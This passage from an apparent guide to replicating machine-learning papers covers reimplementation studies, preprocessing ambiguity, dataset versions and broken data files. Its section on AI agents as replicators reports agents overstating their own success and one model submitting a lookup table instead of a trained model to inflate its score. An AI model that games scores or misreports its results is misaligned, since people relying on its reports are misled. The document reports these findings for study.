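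Another weight shows how misleading the regression can be. Failing to specify the random seed has a weight of +0.88, as though it helped. This is probably because the team could notice the problem only where they had code to inspect, and they could usually replicate papers with code. The same flaw affects the team's conclusion that the quality of code documentation does not matter. They did find that they could replicate most papers with code even when the code was incomplete or poorly documented.

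The regression is best read as a description of these 22 papers. It suggests checking the dataset's version and split early, because every paper in this sample with a problem in either one failed.

### Raff's 255 papers

In an older and much larger study, Raff tried to implement 255 papers between 2012 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. The papers were published from 1984 onwards, and he succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding.

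Of the features Raff examined, a paper's readability was most strongly associated with successful replication. He measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a more or less complete implementation, and he succeeded with all 45 papers that he needed to read only once. This measure is partly circular, because a paper that is easy to implement will take fewer readings. He also succeeded more often with papers that gave their hyperparameters and less often with papers that had more equations per page. He never succeeded with a paper that needed a computing cluster.

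Despite the size of the sample, 63.5% is not a good estimate for machine learning as a whole, because one person, Raff, made all the attempts. He chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing. Some described well-known algorithms that others had already reimplemented and explained in lecture notes. Gundersen and colleagues think the rate is probably too high for these reasons. It also can't be compared with their 33%, because Raff could spend years on a paper and used a different definition of success.

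Raff's main argument, which doesn't depend on the exact rate, is that a scientifically complete paper should allow others to obtain its results without the authors' code. If they can't, the paper may have a vague explanation, a missing detail or a description that differs from the code. Rerunning the code can succeed despite all three problems, so reimplementation is in this sense a harder test. In Raff's sample, whether the authors released code had no significant relationship with whether his reimplementation succeeded.

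A failed reimplementation does not necessarily mean that the finding is wrong, and Raff rarely suspected that the results he could not reproduce were false. A replicator who wants to find out whether the method works as described should write the program before opening any released code, while one who mainly needs a working version should read everything available from the start.

### AI agents as replicators

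Recent studies have given the same work to AI agents, which makes it possible to run hundreds of attempts under the same rules. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents the same 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Each agent tried each paper once, with a target, a tolerance and a fixed budget of computing time. The team had chosen about equal numbers of papers at each level of release, and the results for the best agent at each level were:

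| Released | Papers | Best agent | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 (15%) |

Without code, the four agents together succeeded in 13 of 132 runs. The most common process error in the study was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of the 400 runs, including 38 of the 132 without code. In another 24 of the runs without code, the agent ran the wrong experiment. Lack of computing time was rarely the obstacle, since failed runs used on average 29% of their budget.

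A run cost $12.21 on average, mostly for computing time. Across all three levels, the average cost per success was $66. If runs without code cost the same as the others, a success without code would cost about $124, because only one in ten of those runs succeeded.

The agents also overreported their own success. They reported success in 128 runs, but the language model that graded the logs confirmed 73 successes in all. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successes and had 10. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the model's grades and largely agreed with it.

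These rates have two limitations. In 76 runs the agent carried out the right procedure but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody has replicated those papers by hand on the same machines, so the mismatch could come from the agent, the paper or chance. The team also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the rates are weak evidence of what the strongest agents can do.

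### Stronger agents and stricter tests

No one has yet published the same test for those models, but several studies from 2026 are similar. Their success rates range from 100% to about one paper in seven, largely because they set very different standards.

Hans and Bilionis report the highest success rate. They barred their agent from using the original code and ran it three times on each of four papers about machine learning in physics and engineering. It matched all 158 targets across the twelve runs. But the agent itself chose the targets and the rule for accepting each one, and both varied between runs on the same paper. Three of the four papers date from 2016 and 2017 and are well known, so the model's training data may have included other people's implementations.

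*ReproAgent* (2026) reports a score of 73.7 out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the code-writing part of PaperBench, a set of 20 machine-learning papers from ICML 2024. The score measures how well the code meets a list of requirements, not whether running it reproduces the published results.

Code that only looks right is less likely to pass a test of the finished product. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two open-weight models the training data for three biology tools. The agents had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access, and received either the tool's full paper or only its abstract. The team then compared each agent's tool with the original on one measure.

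For a tool that designs molecules, all four agents scored at worst about two percent below the original. For ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score with the full paper and 101.0% with only the abstract. The agent did not need the paper's full description to match the original, so its success is little evidence that the description is complete. The agents could use any design, and they tuned it for the one measure used for scoring. Some may also have remembered the public code, and the team found moderate evidence of this.

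The third tool, RFdiffusion3, generates protein structures and is the most complex. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on it, but had submitted a lookup table of known structures instead of a trained model. The two best attempts by Claude Opus 5 scored about 60%, but almost none of their structures contained a beta sheet, a common shape that nearly all of the original's structures had. In both cases, the score overstated the quality of the work. Attempts cost between $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool.

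In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) asked agents to replicate one figure from a paper within an hour, without seeing the original figure. They trained a small model to direct a coding agent, and by their automated grading it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 on most tasks. They attribute this to the small model implementing the mechanism behind the claim instead of writing the expected output into the program, and scaling experiments down without changing what the experiments tested. A human replicator can check agent-written code for the same two things.

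The strictest of these tests has the lowest success rate. *PaperBenchX* (UniPat AI, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and software, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 93 papers from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. The testers deleted all the output, reran each agent's program from scratch, and graded only the new output against criteria the agent had not seen. The best combination passed more than 90% of the weighted criteria on 13 papers (14%), and no combination did so on 71 papers. Average scores were much higher, up to 59%. The agents often built and ran a reasonable experiment but failed to show that its result supported the paper's claim.

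Most of these papers are not about machine learning and need specialised simulation software, so the 14% does not carry over directly to a paper like the invented one. The result still shows the same weakness that Salunkhe and colleagues found in cheaper models, which is too little checking. Stronger agents do much better when they have the authors' code. In *ReproBridge*, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three Claude models succeeded on 76.4% of tasks from the original repositories, although people had already replicated all of these tasks.

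Reproducing the same paper more than once can expose some of the errors. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to test 2,226 papers during a 19-day event that Hugging Face organised around ICML 2026. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers, and some apparent refutations turned out to be wrong when others reviewed them.

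## Rebuilding unreleased preprocessing

Suppose a video paper is released with its model code but without the script that prepared the clips, and describes that script in only one sentence: "We sampled 16 frames from each clip and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels." Ten replicators could each write such a script in an afternoon, but their scripts would probably produce ten different sets of files.

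If a paper gives only the size of the preprocessed output, such as 16 square frames per video clip, many different programs can produce it. The frames may be spread over the whole clip or come consecutively from the middle. The program may make a wide frame square by squashing it, cropping the sides or adding black bars. All of these options work with the released model code, so training will start without an error whichever one the replicator picks.

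The possibilities multiply. If the authors left $n$ steps open and step $i$ has $k_i$ plausible readings, the number of possible pipelines (complete sequences of preprocessing steps) is

$$N = k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_n$$

Six open steps with two readings each give $2^6 = 64$ pipelines, even if the order of the steps is known.

### Which items stay in

Authors usually discard some raw items before training, such as clips that are too short or patients with too few measurements. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, measured how well outsiders can repeat such filters from a written description. They took 28 studies that used MIMIC, a freely available database of records from a Boston hospital, to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They applied each study's published rules to the database and compared the number of patients left with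 the number the study reported.

In half of the 38 experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the original. Four examples show the spread:

| Patients included, according to the paper | Published number | Rebuilt number | Published share who died | Rebuilt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code for acute kidney injury | 1,400 | 4,741 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
| Adults with more than six notes and 100 words of notes | 10,202 | 21,969 | Not given | 13.5% |
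| Diagnosis codes for alcohol withdrawal, and other rules | 3,054 | 1,985 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| First stays with four basic measurements, and other rules | 10,066 | 10,696 | 17.0% | 6.4% |

If anything, "half" is generous. Seven experiments matched the reported group size exactly, but they were bound to, because the original researchers had drawn a random sample of a stated size or used a ready-made competition dataset. Of the other 31, 17 were off by 25% or more. The rebuilt group was too large in 27 of the 31, which suggests that the original researchers had applied filters they did not mention.

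Many papers omitted the minimum length of stay, the minimum age for adults, or how they handled second admissions. A replicator reading "excluded patients missing data" has to guess which measurements were required, while "at least 1 heart rate observation" can be coded directly. Some papers included only medical intensive-care patients, which could mean patients in the medical unit or patients under the care of its doctors, and the two groups can differ.

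Johnson and colleagues did not contact any authors, and some of the original studies used an older version of MIMIC with slightly different admission times. Both factors probably widened the gaps. On the other hand, the team excluded two studies whose rules were too complicated to apply.

Missing values pose a similar problem. A program can drop a patient who has no blood-pressure reading, or fill the gap with the average or the last known value. Doctors may order fewer tests for patients who are doing well, so dropping incomplete records can leave a sicker group with a higher death rate. Filling the gaps keeps every patient but gives the model invented measurements.

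Duplicates also change the data, particularly if copies of one item end up in different parts of the split. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) examined the released data for KGIN, a system that recommends items such as songs or products to users. In its music dataset, the training and test parts overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users. The researchers merged the two parts, removed the duplicates and drew a new split. A simple method that recommends what similar users liked then included 20.0% of the test items in its top 20 suggestions, up from 13.0%. A cruder method, which recommends the most popular items to everyone, fell from 2.2% to 1.5%. Because the same repair moved the two scores in opposite directions, a replicator can't correct for such a fault by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

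Datasets with the same name may contain different items. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, points out that a popular English-to-German test set from a 2014 translation competition exists in two versions. The organisers removed about 10% of the sentences after finding problems, which left 2,737, and later released a corrected set of 3,004. Many researchers did not know this and did not specify which set they had used. Gundersen's team assumed that a dataset with an identical name was the right one, which is a sensible starting point but would not catch a case like this.

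### What happens to the values

Once the items are fixed, preprocessing changes the numbers inside them. Normalising puts measurements on a common scale, usually by subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A pixel with a brightness of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.67 after subtracting a mean of 0.45 and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.225. Another common recipe stretches the scale to run from −1 to 1, which turns the same pixel into 0.20. If the model starts from pretrained weights, the replicator should use the recipe from the pretraining, because a different one shifts every input away from the values those weights were fitted to.

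Resampling video to another frame rate changes how much time the model's input covers. Sixteen consecutive frames cover 0.64 seconds at 25 frames per second but only 0.27 seconds at 60. In a tennis serve, the longer clip could show the swing and the shorter one only a raised arm.

The way images are resized can change a score by a lot. When a program shrinks an image, each new pixel stands for many old ones. Some resizing functions average all the old pixels, while simpler ones use only a few neighbours, which leaves jagged edges known as aliasing. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) measured the effect on FID, a score for image generators that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and two identical sets score zero.

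One of its tests compared real photographs shrunk with a careful function to the same photographs shrunk with aliased functions, so any distance between the two sets came from the resizing. The choice of function greatly changed the internal responses of the network that FID relies on. In another comparison, an aliased function raised the score to 7, and picking out single pixels raised it above 10. But on several common datasets of faces and animals, the aliased functions gave lower, and so seemingly better, scores. A replicator's FID may therefore be better than the published one only because the replicator used a worse resizing function.

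For text, the comparable step is tokenising. Post's experiment is a clean one because the translations never changed. He took the output of one translation system from a 2017 competition and computed its BLEU score several times. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in a machine translation also appear in a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Post varied only the treatment of the text before the count. For German to English, the scores were:

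| Treatment of the text | Capital letters count | Capital letters ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used Moses tokeniser | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| The same, with compound words split | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| Tokeniser in the competition's official scoring script | 33.0 | 34.2 |

The gap between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tokenisations is 1.8 points if capitals count, and averages about one point across the twelve language pairs. Post notes that many reported improvements are smaller. Varying the treatment of capitals as well widens the German gap to three points. The most misleading variant replaced rare words with a placeholder in both the machine and human translations. For English to Finnish, this raised the score from 22.2 to 25.4, because two placeholders count as a match even if they replaced different words. Post describes this as a hypothetical mistake, though an easy one to make. An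 early version of his own workflow changed scores by half a point because it processed the human translation.

He then tried to find out which treatment seven influential papers had used, but could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a scoring tool that does its own tokenising and prints a line recording the settings. It removes most of the guessing, but a replicator still has to choose the right option. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example using glosses, written labels for signs such as "FAMILIE1*". SacreBLEU's default setting separates symbols like the asterisk from the word and counts matching asterisks as matching words. One pair of gloss sentences scored 25.61 with this setting and 10.18 without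 it. The gap would probably differ over a whole test set, since a single short sentence exaggerates such effects.

### Order and split

Two replicators can choose the same steps and still get different data if they run them in a different order, or if one runs a step once and the other repeats it. For example, many recommender papers keep only users and items with at least ten interactions. Take a user who has rated ten films, one of which only six people have rated. The user filter keeps her, but the film filter then removes the rare film, leaving her with nine ratings. If the program stops there, she stays in the dataset with too few ratings. If it repeats both filters until nothing changes, it removes her too, which may leave another film with fewer than ten ratings.

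The KGIN paper describes a filter that keeps only users and items with at least ten interactions, but Shehzad and colleagues found some with fewer in the released data. A replicator who followed the description correctly would therefore have built a different dataset from the released one. The filter may have been run only once.

The replicator should split the data before computing values such as the mean for normalising or the averages that fill missing values, and should compute them from the training part alone. Otherwise, the test data influence the training data. Semmelrock and colleagues list filling gaps with the help of test data as a form of leakage. If the original pipeline probably computed these values before the split, the replicator can run that order as a separate, labelled variant.

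Written descriptions leave the split more ambiguous than any other step. "An 80/20 split" can mean splitting each user's history, splitting all interactions together, or holding out the most recent ones, and it doesn't specify which items went where. In the invented paper, the test clips are public, but the validation clips may have been chosen at random or by keeping clips from the same recording together.

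Even a released split may not match its description. In *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers*, Ferrari Dacrema, Benigni and Ferro (2025) examined ten recommender papers, most of them from SIGIR, a leading information retrieval conference. They counted how often each item occurred in the training and test parts. In a random 80/20 split, an item with 50 interactions should have about 10 of them in the test part, give or take three. If it has 25, the split does not match its description. They found several serious anomalies of this kind.

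The team could not run the experiments for one of the ten papers because its preprocessed files were missing, nothing explained the order in which to run the scripts, much of the relevant code was disabled, and the authors did not reply. For the other nine, the team used the original code, datasets and settings, repaired the faults it found, and reproduced slightly less than half of the reported results. The test was lenient, since a dataset counted as reproduced if any one metric came within 2% of the published value. The study does not isolate the effect of preprocessing, but it shows that files obtained from the authors still need checking.

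### Working back from the published numbers

Papers that describe their preprocessing in one sentence often contain many numbers that depend on it. A replicator can use these numbers to test each guess about the preprocessing before training anything. They may be in tables, captions, appendices, the paper that introduced the dataset, or the released code. Suppose the released model code has a training schedule with batches of 16 clips and 589 steps per epoch. If the last batch can be smaller than the rest, the training set has between 9,409 and 9,424 clips.

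The replicator then applies the filters one at a time and writes down the number of items left after each. Let the invented authors also report that they trained on 9,412 clips "after removing short clips and duplicates", from a public training part of 10,000:

| Filter tried (invented) | Clips left |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Remove clips under one second | 9,871 |
| Remove clips under two seconds | 9,530 |
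| Remove clips under two seconds, then exact duplicates | 9,412 |
| Remove clips under two seconds, then near-duplicates | 9,188 |

An exact match with the paper's count after a handful of attempts is good evidence that the rebuilt filter is right, because a wrong one is unlikely to leave exactly 9,412 clips. If the count is a little high, the original preprocessing may have included one more small filter, as it probably did in many of the hospital studies.

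A rebuilt dataset can match the original in size but not in content. Johnson and colleagues described the last patient group in the table above as one of their most faithful reconstructions, and credited a PhD thesis that sets out the rules in full. The rebuilt group is within 7% of the original in size, but only 6.4% of its patients died, compared with 17.0% in the original, so either the patients or the definition of the outcome still differed. Replicators should therefore compare the share of each label as well as the total.

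Label shares can also reveal an unwritten rule. Three of the hospital studies predicted death within a year of leaving hospital and reported much lower death rates than Johnson and colleagues found. The team suspected that the original researchers had excluded patients who died in hospital and thought this too obvious to mention. In the rebuilt group for one of these studies, 24.6% of patients had died within the year and 12.5% had died in hospital. The difference, 12.1%, equals the published rate. For deaths within 30 days, the same subtraction gives 3.9%, and the published rate was 3.7%. These matches make the explanation convincing.

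If a paper with two classes omits the label share, it may be possible to calculate it. Accuracy $A$, precision $P$ (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of actual positives that the model finds) are tied together by the share of positives $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{1 - A}{1 - 2R + R/P}$$

With an accuracy of 90%, a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%, the share of positives, $\pi$, is 0.1 / 0.6, or one in six. If the rebuilt test set has one positive in three, something is wrong with it. An impossible answer, such as a share above 100%, points to an error in the paper or to metrics averaged in a way the paper doesn't state. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 100 highly cited papers on medical images, about 30% of which reported metrics that contradicted one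 another.

The number of decimal places in a reported accuracy is a smaller clue to the size of the test set. The accuracy of a single run on 1,000 clips never has more than one decimal place when written as a percentage. If the invented paper had reported 79.89% for a single run, its test set could not have held 1,000 clips, but 759 correct answers out of 950 would fit.

The last check is to run a simple baseline, preferably one with no settings to tune. In recommender papers, one such baseline recommends the most popular items to everyone. Its score depends only on the data and the scoring code, so if a paper reports it, a replicator with the right data should reproduce it almost exactly. In the KGIN case, the two versions of the music dataset gave scores that differed by almost a third. For classification, a baseline that always guesses the most common category has an accuracy equal to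 that category's share of the test set.

Baselines can mislead a replicator who uses them to judge the original model rather than to check the rebuilt data. Johnson and colleagues trained two standard models on their rebuilt groups without tuning them. Logistic regression did at least as well as the best published model in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did so in 82%. The researchers take this as a sign that extracting the data well matters more than papers suggest by usually mentioning it only briefly, although they acknowledge that the groups differed. In the study with the hidden rule about hospital deaths, gradient boosting scored 0.959 for predicting deaths within 30 days, against 0.858 for the published model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. But the rebuilt task was much easier because it included patients who died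 during the hospital stay that the model had data on.

### Where else the steps may be

Authors rarely write a new pipeline for each paper, so their earlier work is the best place to look for missing steps. One team that built a recommender model reported copying settings for three of the comparison models from its own previous paper, and it probably reused other parts too. The first author's and research group's repositories, older versions of the current repository, and theses are worth searching. Another team's paper did not mention that it had split compound words, and Post found this only on the project's web page.

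The authors may have changed their preprocessing since they released an earlier repository. The replicator should run that repository's script and check the resulting counts against the new paper before relying on the script.

Each guess needs an entry in the record of gaps described in the previous section, along with any evidence for it. The entry should show whether the guess has been checked, as in "removed clips under twoseconds, count matches exactly", or is unconfirmed, as in "cut off the sides, our guess". Saving the data after every stage, with the number of items in the file name, also helps avoid starting again after a later correction.

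Searching the authors' code often fails because authors tend to share little beyond the model. The most detailed evidence comes from recommender research, where *We share our code online* (Shehzad, Breuer and colleagues, 2025) examined 65 papers that a top-ranked conference had published over three years. About two thirds came with the proposed model's code, but only eight came with code for the baselines, the older models it was supposed to beat. Fewer still gave the baselines' settings, and none explained exactly how the authors had chosen them.

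These papers mostly claim that a new model beats older ones, so a replicator who has only the new model can check just half of the comparison. The improvement may come from a badly tuned baseline, and the replicator cannot tell without the baseline code. Without a baseline, the replicator also loses one of the best tests of rebuilt data. In the study of intent-aware recommenders mentioned earlier, only five of 13 papers came with code that the replicators could run with reasonable effort. For KGIN and another of the five, the original researchers had shared the data splits but no code for the baselines, preprocessing or tuning.

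Newer papers are no better. In *Reproducibility of LLM-based Recommender Systems Research*, Shehzad and Jannach (2026) looked at 64 papers on recommenders that use large language models. Nearly two thirds shared code, but none gave every detail needed to reproduce the results. Of the 39 that fine-tuned a language model, only about 15% supplied complete materials for that step. *DataRec* (2024) presents an open-source library for standardising data preparation in recommender research, which helps with future papers if their authors adopt it.

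Code is scarcer in medical prediction. Only three of the 28 hospital studies had public code. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found public code for 12.2% of 3,967 articles that developed or tested prediction models and cited TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for such models, or its newer version for AI. The share was still only 15.8% in 2025. That year, 29.7% of articles citing the AI version shared code, compared with 11.8% of those citing the original, though researchers who cite the newer guideline may already be more inclined to share.

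Destefanis and colleagues graded 101 papers that used machine learning to predict faulty software, treating the raw data, the extraction method and the processed dataset as separate items. For each item, they asked whether the paper identified it, described it and made it available, whether it was likely to last, and whether others could adapt it. Almost half of the papers gave too little information to be replicated easily. Checking the items separately also helps replicators, since a paper that links to its raw data can look complete when the processed data are missing.

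### Running all 64 pipelines

Some preprocessing details will usually remain unclear even after a replicator has checked the counts, the model code and the authors' earlier repositories. In the invented paper, six are left, each with two possible readings. Reporting a single score based on one reading of each hides how much the score depends on the guesses. The replicator can run all 64 combinations instead.

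Doing so with the full model would take too long. If one training run lasts three days, 64 runs take 192 days. The smallest version of the released model might train in 20 minutes, so all 64 runs take a little over 21 hours on one machine. Here are the six choices, with an invented result for each. The last column compares the average score of the 32 pipelines that use one reading with the average of the 32 that use the other:

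| Step | One reading | Other reading | Average difference (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing 16 frames | Spread over the whole clip | Consecutive, from the middle | 2.4 points |
| Making the picture square | Cut off the sides | Squash it | 1.2 points |
| Shrinking the picture | Average all the pixels | Skip some pixels | 0.7 points |
| Frame rate | Keep the original rate | Convert to 25 per second first | 0.3 points |
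| Normalising | Mean of the training clips | Mean used in pretraining | 0.2 points |
| Saving the frames | As compressed pictures | Without loss | 0.1 points |

The 64 invented scores, measured on the 950 test clips that open, run from 74.0% to 79.5%. This range is the result to report, along with the table and the full list of scores. Its width matters more than its position, because a small model will usually score lower than the full one that produced the published 80.0%. A spread of 5.5 points means that preprocessing alone could hide or create a three-point improvement over an earlier model. If the paper's main claim is such an improvement, the replicator can run the earlier model through the same 64 pipelines and report how many times the new model scores higher. It may do so in all 64, even though the scores vary widely.

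Part of the spread is due to chance. Suppose the replicator repeats one pipeline with ten seeds and finds that the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Then 64 runs of that pipeline would typically span about 1.9 points from lowest to highest. The averages in the table vary less because each covers 32 runs, and chance would typically change the difference between two of them by about $0.4 \times \sqrt{2/32} = 0.1$ points. The effect of compressed frames is therefore no larger than noise, but the choice of frames clearly matters.

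Averages can also hide choices that depend on one another. Converting the frame rate first changes how many seconds 16 consecutive frames cover, but hardly changes which moments the frames show when they are spread over the whole clip. The average difference of 0.3 could therefore be 0.6 for consecutive frames and 0 for spread-out frames. Running every combination shows this dependence, which changing one step at a time from a single starting point would miss.

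The small model may rank the pipelines differently from the full model. The replicator can check by training the full model on a few of them, such as those with the lowest, middle and highest scores, chosen before any full run starts. If the budget allows only three pipelines, it makes sense to vary the frames and the picture shape, which mattered most, and keep the other steps fixed.

The earlier warning against keeping whichever reading gives the published score matters more here. The 64 scores are spread over 5.5 points, so neighbouring scores are on average less than 0.1 points apart. If the published score had been misprinted as 76.3% or 78.1%, some pipeline would very likely have come close to that too. The match on 9,412 clips is stronger evidence, because a wrong filter would rarely produce that count and it doesn't change between runs.

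In the invented case, the published 80.0% is higher than every pipeline's score, so the closest pipeline is the one with the highest score. A replicator who reported only "79.5%, close to the published 80.0%" would leave out 63 lower scores.

Matching several published numbers is better evidence than matching one, but a second match may add little, because a pipeline that makes the clips easier to classify tends to raise every model's score together. A sample of the authors' prepared clips or a short reply to an email is more useful because it doesn't depend on scores. If the authors reply that they took consecutive frames, the replicator can rule out 32 of the 64 rows and report the narrower range without any new runs.

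## Finding and handling broken or missing data files

A correct preprocessing script can still produce the wrong data if the files it reads are missing or damaged. In the invented paper, 50 of the 1,000 test clips will not open. The replicator first has to find out why, because a clip that its uploader deleted needs a different remedy from one whose download stopped halfway.

### Four faults

| Fault | How it usually arises | What the replicator finds |
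|---|---|---|
| The file is gone | The uploader deletes a video or makes it private, or a website closes | An error message instead of a file |
| The file is cut short or unreadable | The download broke off, or the server sent an error page and the script saved it as an image | A file that will not open, or that stops early |
| The contents have changed | Someone put another image at the same address, or a host re-encoded the file | A file that opens normally |
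| The dataset is a different version | The maintainers removed, corrected or added items | Sound files whose number or labels differ from the paper's |

Most of these faults come from how researchers share large datasets. Copyright often prevents them from distributing other people's photos and videos, so they publish a list of web addresses and everyone downloads their own copy. Over the years the addresses stop working (link rot). An address that still works may lead to different content. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of consent in web-scraped datasets, points out that the owner of an address can replace the image there.

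Downloading can also create broken files. *Theia* (2026), which rebuilt part of the disaster photo collection Incidents1M, describes how partial downloads and error pages saved as images can build up unnoticed. Its downloader writes each image to a temporary file and gives it its final name only after checking that every byte has arrived, so an interrupted download is never mistaken for a finished one.

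A dataset's version can change for good reasons. Many image generators were trained on LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images with captions. After researchers at Stanford found that some links led to suspected child sexual abuse material, LAION (2024), the organisation behind the list, published a cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. The original release is no longer available, and nobody should look for a copy. Anyone replicating a paper that used it has to use the replacement and say so. Version differences are easy to overlook and can be serious. Gundersen and colleagues could not replicate any of the five papers in which they noticed one.

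### Checking the files in order

The cheapest checks come first, so that the slow ones are not wasted on a download that obviously failed.

1. Count the files in each split and category, and compare the totals with the paper and the dataset's own description. The match should be exact. Kinetics-700, a collection of YouTube clips sorted by human action, came out with 545,317 training clips, and its 2020 edition with 545,793. Anyone who accepted a difference of 0.1% could mistake one for the other.
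2. Sort the files by size. Empty files come first, and a run of small files with exactly the same size is often one error page saved under many names.
3. Compute a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the published one if there is one. Files that share a checksum with one another are exact copies.
4. Decode every image, clip and recording to its end. Many programs read only the beginning of a file when they open it, so a clip can seem fine and then stop after four seconds. A photo that was cut short may open with its lower half grey.
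5. Compare the decoded length of each clip with the length that the file states and with the length the dataset promises, which is about ten seconds for Kinetics.
6. Check the labels. Count how many files each category has, then look at a few from every category. This is often the only way to notice that a file shows a "video unavailable" notice instead of a guitarist.

In the invented paper, the count is exactly 1,000 test clips, and the fault appears only at the fourth step. Decoding everything takes time but is usually practical. The original Kinetics-400 had about 306,000 clips, totaling about 850 hours of video, and a computer that decodes at 50 times playing speed would finish them in about 17 hours.

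The decoding step is still necessary when the checksum matches. A match shows that the replicator's copy is the same as the publisher's, but the publisher's copy may have been broken from the start.

### Why a sound file can fail a checksum

A checksum is a code computed from a file's bytes, and changing a single byte gives a completely different code. This makes checksums very good at catching damage, but saving a photo again, shrinking it slightly or converting a clip to another video format also changes the checksum, even if nobody could see the difference. A mismatch therefore shows that the two files are not identical, and the replicator still has to find out whether the difference matters.

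*Stereotypes in Search Engine Results* (2016) had this problem when matching images from different sites, because common checksums such as MD5 and SHA-1 treat a resized copy as a new image. It used a difference hash instead, which is a code computed from what the picture looks like:

1. Shrink the image to 9 by 8 pixels.
2. Convert it to shades of grey.
3. Compare each pixel with its neighbour in the same row, which gives eight comparisons in each of the eight rows.
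4. Write a 1 if the left pixel is brighter and a 0 if it is not.

The result is a code of 64 ones and zeros. Two copies of the same photo should have identical codes or codes that differ in only a few places.

These codes, called perceptual hashes, tolerate some changes to an image better than others. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), the best method for enlarged images gave 97.9% of them the same code as the original, but mirroring an image often made its code look unrelated. *Dataset Collections* (2026) tested a perceptual hash on 883 medical scans. The hash still recognised 96.2% of them after the researchers cut off extreme brightness values, but fewer than 9% after they shifted or cropped the scans by a few voxels (three-dimensional pixels). False matches were rarer than one in 100,000. A match is therefore good evidence that two files show the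 same thing, but someone should look at both files when the codes don't match.

Even a file that passes the checks may change the score, since the choice of resizing function alone can. A replicator with re-encoded copies should record this with the other guesses about preprocessing.

For text, the replicator can compare the words themselves. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web documents, tested in August 2026 how much of its material others could still download. It counted how many documents it could download, how many yielded any text, how many were at least 80% similar to the archived version (measured by shared five-word sequences), and how many were identical. It divided each count by the full sample, not by the number that passed the previous stage. This is worth copying, because saying that 98% of the downloaded files decoded is misleading if a third of the files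 never arrived.

### How data loaders hide bad files

A single unreadable file can crash a training run that has been going for days. To prevent this, programmers often write the data loader so that it carries on after an error. It can do this in several ways, and each affects the score differently. Suppose the invented model is right on 80% of the 950 readable test clips, which is 760 clips:

| What the loader does with a broken clip | Clips counted | Correct | Score |
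|---|---|---|---|
| Skips it | 950 | 760 | 80.0% |
| Loads another clip and that clip's label | 1,000 | About 800 | About 80% |
| Returns blank frames | 1,000 | 760 | 76.0% |

The last row assumes the model gets every blank clip wrong. In practice, it will tend to give them all the same answer and may get one or two right by luck. The four-point difference comes entirely from the loader, because the model and readable clips are the same in every row.

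Substitution is the hardest to notice because the clip count is still 1,000, as expected, even though about 50 clips are repeats. In a worse variant, the loader returns the replacement clip's frames with the broken clip's label, so most of those 50 answers count as wrong and the score falls to around 76% again.

Skipping broken clips during training shortens each pass through the data and may leave some categories with fewer examples. Replacing them with blank frames is worse, because the model learns to associate a black screen with the broken clip's label, such as "playing guitar". Neither problem stops the program, so both easily become the kind of silent fault that Li and colleagues found to be common in released code.

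To find out how a loader handles broken or missing files, the replicator can search its code for error handling and read what the code does after catching an error. The replicator can also run the loader without the model and count the distinct file names it returns. For the test set, the safest setting is to stop at the first file that will not decode.

The authors' data loader is worth reading even if the replicator plans to write a new one. Suppose a paper reports 80.0% on a set of 1,000 clips, and the replicator finds that 50 of them are broken. If the loader released with the model code skips broken clips, and those 50 were already broken when the authors ran it, the published figure may be 760 out of 950 rather than 800 out of 1,000.

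### How much linked datasets lose

The makers of Kinetics have counted their own losses. Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, compared the number of clips in each edition at its release with the number still available on 14 October 2020. Another team at around the same time, in *MoViNets* (2021), a paper on video models for phones, did the same on 20 September. These are the results for the validation clips:

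| Edition | Released | Clips at release | 20 September 2020 | 14 October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | May 2017 | 20,000 | 17,686 (88.4%) | 18,059 (90.3%) |
| Kinetics-600 | August 2018 | 30,000 | 27,764 (92.5%) | 28,366 (94.6%) |
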